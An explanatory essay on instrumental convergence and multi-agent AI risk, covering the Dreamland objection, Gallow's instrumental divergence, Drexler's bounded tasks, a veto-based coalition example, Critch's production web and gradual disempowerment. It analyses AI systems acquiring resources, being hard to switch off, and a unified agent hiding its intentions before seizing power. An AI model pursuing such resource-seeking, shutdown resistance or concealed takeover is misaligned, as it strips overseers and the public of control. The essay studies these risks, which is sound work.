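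Thorstad objects to the counting itself. He imagines replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. Defenders of the theorem could accept this, but then designers would have an easy way to make AI harmless. Defenders could instead reply that a sensible agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much the same, but then the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will value, and the argument about the off switch loses support too. The objection works well against the theorem as a forecast, but it doesn't refute the simpler point that a system usually can't finish its work once it is off.

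In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants the assumption that a superintelligent agent's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. It follows that in any single decision between two options, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one. An agent whose only desire is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and gather resources on the way. Similarly, being a billionaire would help Gallow with many aims, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because of the time it would take and the risk of failure.

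Gallow does find some biases in decisions with several options or several stages. The agent tends to favour plans that leave less to chance, keep its present desires, and make choices that allow more choices later. Suppose it is offered five prizes, one a day, and taking one ends the game. If each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, it has a four in five chance of passing up the first. This agrees with Turner and colleagues.

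But an agent can risk its life by keeping more choices open. Suppose it can stop safely or play a round of Russian roulette, and gets the same choice again each time it survives, for up to five rounds. It has six possible plans, and five of them begin with pulling the trigger. An agent that was equally likely to follow any of the six would probably risk its life at once. Gallow concludes that the thesis is mostly false but contains some truth. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even the bias towards keeping one's desires, arguing that being rational about means doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

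These criticisms are strongest against predictions about a single alien mind whose goals nobody knows, and weaker against predictions about an industry, where the goals are not random. Most company owners want profit, and money is useful for nearly anything. Owners set up their companies to earn it, so predicting that a company will try to earn more doesn't require a theorem about all possible goals.

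### Bounded tasks and useful systems

Drexler accepts that instrumental convergence follows from goals of indefinite scope and duration, but denies that useful AI needs such goals. He recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky noting, around 1990, that even a goal as narrow as playing the best possible game of chess could justify turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. The words "best possible" make that goal open-ended, whereas a program that has to translate one sentence gains nothing by surviving after it has finished.

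Drexler thinks that nearly all practical work divides into bounded tasks like this, but he also observes that a whole economy of such systems would move towards the goals on Bostrom's list. People keep software running when it is useful. Security services protect systems from tampering. Researchers make AI more intelligent, competition improves technology, and firms acquire resources by selling things people want, or sometimes by fraud. Drexler calls these tendencies tropisms, the biological term for movements like a plant's growth towards light. He warns against treating them as the will of a superintelligent agent, since the global economy has long shown the same tendencies without having a will.

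In a later essay, *The Resource Frame* (revised January 2026), Drexler adds an argument about selection. Every animal's ancestors survived long enough to reproduce, so evolution shaped its abilities around survival. Training adjusts a model's parameters to make it better at its tasks, and the model's continued existence is not part of the objective. Drexler compares this to the breeding of domestic animals, which people chose for traits like docility and strength, often leaving them less able to live in the wild.

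The essay allows for exceptions. Language models learn from text by and about people who want to survive and gain power, and they can imitate these motives. Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour, and someone could build an AI company to maximise profit. Drexler claims only that dangerous drives don't appear by default and that developers can build very capable systems without them.

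This is a good reason to doubt that each new model will want to survive. It applies less to an ecosystem, where being useful is a way to persist. Developers keep running the models that attract customers and retire the others. Chickens outnumber people by about three to one because people want meat and eggs. Selection for usefulness could likewise make AI systems multiply and use more land and electricity without giving any of them a drive to expand.

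The outcome then depends on who selects the systems. As long as people are the customers, AI systems have to please them. Drexler worries mainly that systems will do this in ways that damage people's judgement and independence, as some social media already does. If AI firms become one another's main customers, a system can succeed by being useful to those firms.

### Three members with vetoes

Members with unrelated goals can also seek resources deliberately and together. Suppose a medical institute, an observatory and a film studio share a fund that they can spend only if all three agree. The table gives the effect of each proposal on each member's utility, compared with leaving the money unspent:

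| Proposal | Institute | Observatory | Studio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for cures | +20 | −10 | −10 | Vetoed |
| Map distant galaxies | −10 | +20 | −10 | Vetoed |
| Make films | −10 | −10 | +20 | Vetoed |
| Build a data centre and share it equally | +5 | +5 | +5 | Approved |

Each member would end up where it started if they funded all three projects in turn, because it would gain 20 once and lose 10 twice. They can all use more computing power, so they buy that instead. If the data centre pays off, they may well build another.

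Someone who watched only the group's joint decisions would never learn that it contained an institute, an observatory and a studio. They would see it turn down every worthwhile project and keep acquiring computers. A model of the group as one agent that wants computing power would also predict how it reacts to obstacles. For example, if the first site falls through, all three members will vote for another one.

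A single agent that weighed cures, galaxies and films against one another would spend some of its resources on each. In this group, vetoes block anything that only one member wants and allow what every member can use, such as resources. The group's joint decisions therefore focus more on acquiring resources than the single agent's would.

The result depends on the costs and payments involved. If the search for cures cost the other two members nothing, they would have no reason to block it, and if the institute could pay them for their votes, some projects would pass. The effect is strongest when members' final goals have little in common and side payments are difficult. It disappears if one member has a bounded goal. For example, an archive that wanted to translate one library and already had enough computers to do so would veto the data centre, because it would lose its share of the money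 and gain nothing.

### When the shares are unequal

So far the members have divided the new computers equally. Now suppose each has 100 units of computing power and the data centre adds 150. A member may also lose something when the others get more, perhaps because they compete for customers or might one day fight. Let each unit a member receives be worth 1 to it, and let each unit that the other two receive on average cost it r. Ignoring the cost of building, all three will accept a division only if r is below the limit in the last column:

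| New units for institute, observatory, studio | Totals afterwards | All accept if r is below |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 50, 50 | 150, 150, 150 | 1 |
| 70, 50, 30 | 170, 150, 130 | 0.5 |
| 130, 10, 10 | 230, 110, 110 | 0.14 |

For example, under the second division the studio gets 30 while the others get 60 on average, so it gains only if 30 is more than 60r. The last division gives every member more computers, including ten more units each for the observatory and the studio, but it leaves the institute with 230 units and the other two with 220 between them. If computing power decides conflicts, the institute could then ignore their vetoes, so the observatory and the studio would be wise to refuse.

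Members that all want computing power therefore cooperate when they can increase the total, divide it fairly and trust the division to last. They come into conflict when the supply is fixed, when relative strength matters most, or when nobody can enforce the shares. Similarly, in Edouard Harris's simulations of agents moving around a grid, the agents' interests in useful positions conflicted more when two agents couldn't occupy the same square.

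Conflict doesn't always stop expansion, though. In most industries, no firm can veto a competitor's data centre. Suppose r is 1 and each member can build 50 units for itself at a cost of 10. A member that builds while the others don't gains 40. If all three build, each loses 10, because the extra computers cancel out and each member has still paid for its own. But a member that doesn't build while the others do loses 50. Each member therefore does better by building whatever the others do, so all three build and end up worse off, which they could have prevented if they had vetoes.

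People outside the group can lose whether its members cooperate or compete. The new data centre needs land, electricity and water. The members won't agree to take these from a fellow member, who would object, but a nearby town has no vote. The more smoothly the members cooperate, the less reason any of them has to take the town's side. Rivalry gives the town a better chance if the studio wants an ally against a project that favours the institute. But rivals in a race may each try to take the water first. To protect itself, the town must have its own veto or something the members need.

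### Expansion that nobody directs

In the examples so far, every member wanted more computing power. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Andrew Critch, 2021) describes a more troubling scenario. Competing technology companies sell software that helps managers run firms, and it works so well that it soon replaces the managers. Firms that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms, in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing, trade more and more with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside.

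Goods become very cheap, so for a long time nobody can show in court that the companies have harmed anyone. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or only appeasing them. By the time people agree that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies eventually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

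Critch then changes the details, but the ending is the same each time. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks and regulators keep up for longer, but countries with strict rules lose business to countries with loose ones. Critch compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and the stray hurries to catch up, and it doesn't matter much who is in front. Similarly, competition rewards faster production whoever provides it. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, explains that in such cases we learn more from the structure of a market, including its monopolies, regulators and unions, than from the choices of particular firms.

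The decline of the working horse shows that a process like this can happen. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Nobody set out to get rid of them. Farmers and carriers bought tractors and trucks one at a time, and a farmer who kept his horses out of loyalty would have had almost no effect on the decline.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, applies similar reasoning to whole societies. They argue that people could lose influence over their economies, cultures and governments without any hostile AI or sudden breakthrough. These institutions serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, the institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes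 the risk as unintentional, involving many agents and no single defining event.

People could lose influence this way even while getting richer. Suppose automated firms that deal mainly with one another make up 5% of an economy and grow by 30% a year, while the rest grows by 3%. The automated firms would make up half of the economy after about 13 years and 95% after about 25. By then, the part that people run would have doubled in size, but its share of the economy would have fallen from 95% to 5%.

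### Would loyal AI systems prevent this?

Unlike horses, people can vote and own the companies. A critic of Critch's story can therefore ask why it would end badly for a firm whose AI really serves its shareholders. That firm could be as automated and efficient as any other and trade in the same network. It could reinvest as much as its rivals for as long as competition required, and spend the proceeds on its owners later. If enough firms were like this, people would keep control of most of the wealth. On this view, the disaster comes from AI systems with the wrong goals, and competition only makes it harder to take the time to get those goals right.

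This is the strongest objection to the production web, and it shows that competition alone isn't enough to produce the ending. But even if every AI served its owner perfectly, someone who owns no shares and has only wages to live on could lose their income and bargaining power. Loyal systems can also do collective harm, as the imagined booking systems did when each served its own users and restaurant tables were left empty. The owners could instruct their systems to negotiate limits on such behaviour, but they would need some way to enforce those limits.

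Another criticism is that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points this out after examining two such accounts, including Kulveit and colleagues'. The assumption is doubtful because losing jobs and influence gives people a reason to interrupt that progress. They can vote for restrictions, refuse permission for data centres or stop buying. These responses could work while firms still need customers, workers and building permits. They would work less well in Critch's later stages, when people depend heavily on firms that need little from them.

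A government may keep serving its people after it stops depending on their work. Norway had a well-established democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it put much of the money into a fund for the public. Equatorial Guinea's government became rich from oil in the 1990s under a president who had ruled since 1979, and most of its people remained poor. The comparison suggests that people have a better chance of keeping their influence if they secure it in law before their labour loses its value. However, Norway's officials, soldiers and judges have always been people, and it isn't clear that such institutions would keep serving the public if AI systems did most of their work.

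Critch thinks loyal systems and better institutions are compatible answers. A production web would be less dangerous if every AI system strongly valued human survival, or if competition were milder. But correcting one company's AI may only move its business to a rival.

### What unity would add

Unlike a production web, a unified agent could hide its intentions everywhere at once and wait for the best moment to act, like the single superintelligence in Bostrom's examples. In a web of competing firms, one that learned of such a plan could gain by exposing it. A unified agent could also treat all of humanity as an obstacle to one goal, while in a divided ecosystem some members will usually have a use for people as customers, allies or owners. The fear of a deliberate, coordinated seizure of power therefore depends heavily on the system being unified or having one member strong enough to act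 alone.

The fear that AI will take up more and more of the world's resources depends much less on the system being a single agent. Such expansion requires either some open-ended goals or just selection for growth, along with resources that their present users can't defend. An economy of AI firms could meet these conditions without any agreement among the firms.

A system could be harder to switch off if it isn't a single agent. A single agent may want to resist, but its operators know what to switch off. A production web has no central switch, even though it has no wish to survive. In one of Critch's versions, governments find that they could shut the web down only by fighting a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them.

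A divided system also has no common goal to protect, but its members may protect the rules that give them power. The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can each veto changes to the UN Charter, including any that would remove their vetoes. When the Council grew from 11 members to 15 in 1965, none of the new seats came with a veto. People who want a say in an ecosystem of AI systems would likewise find it easier to get one while helping to write the rules than later.
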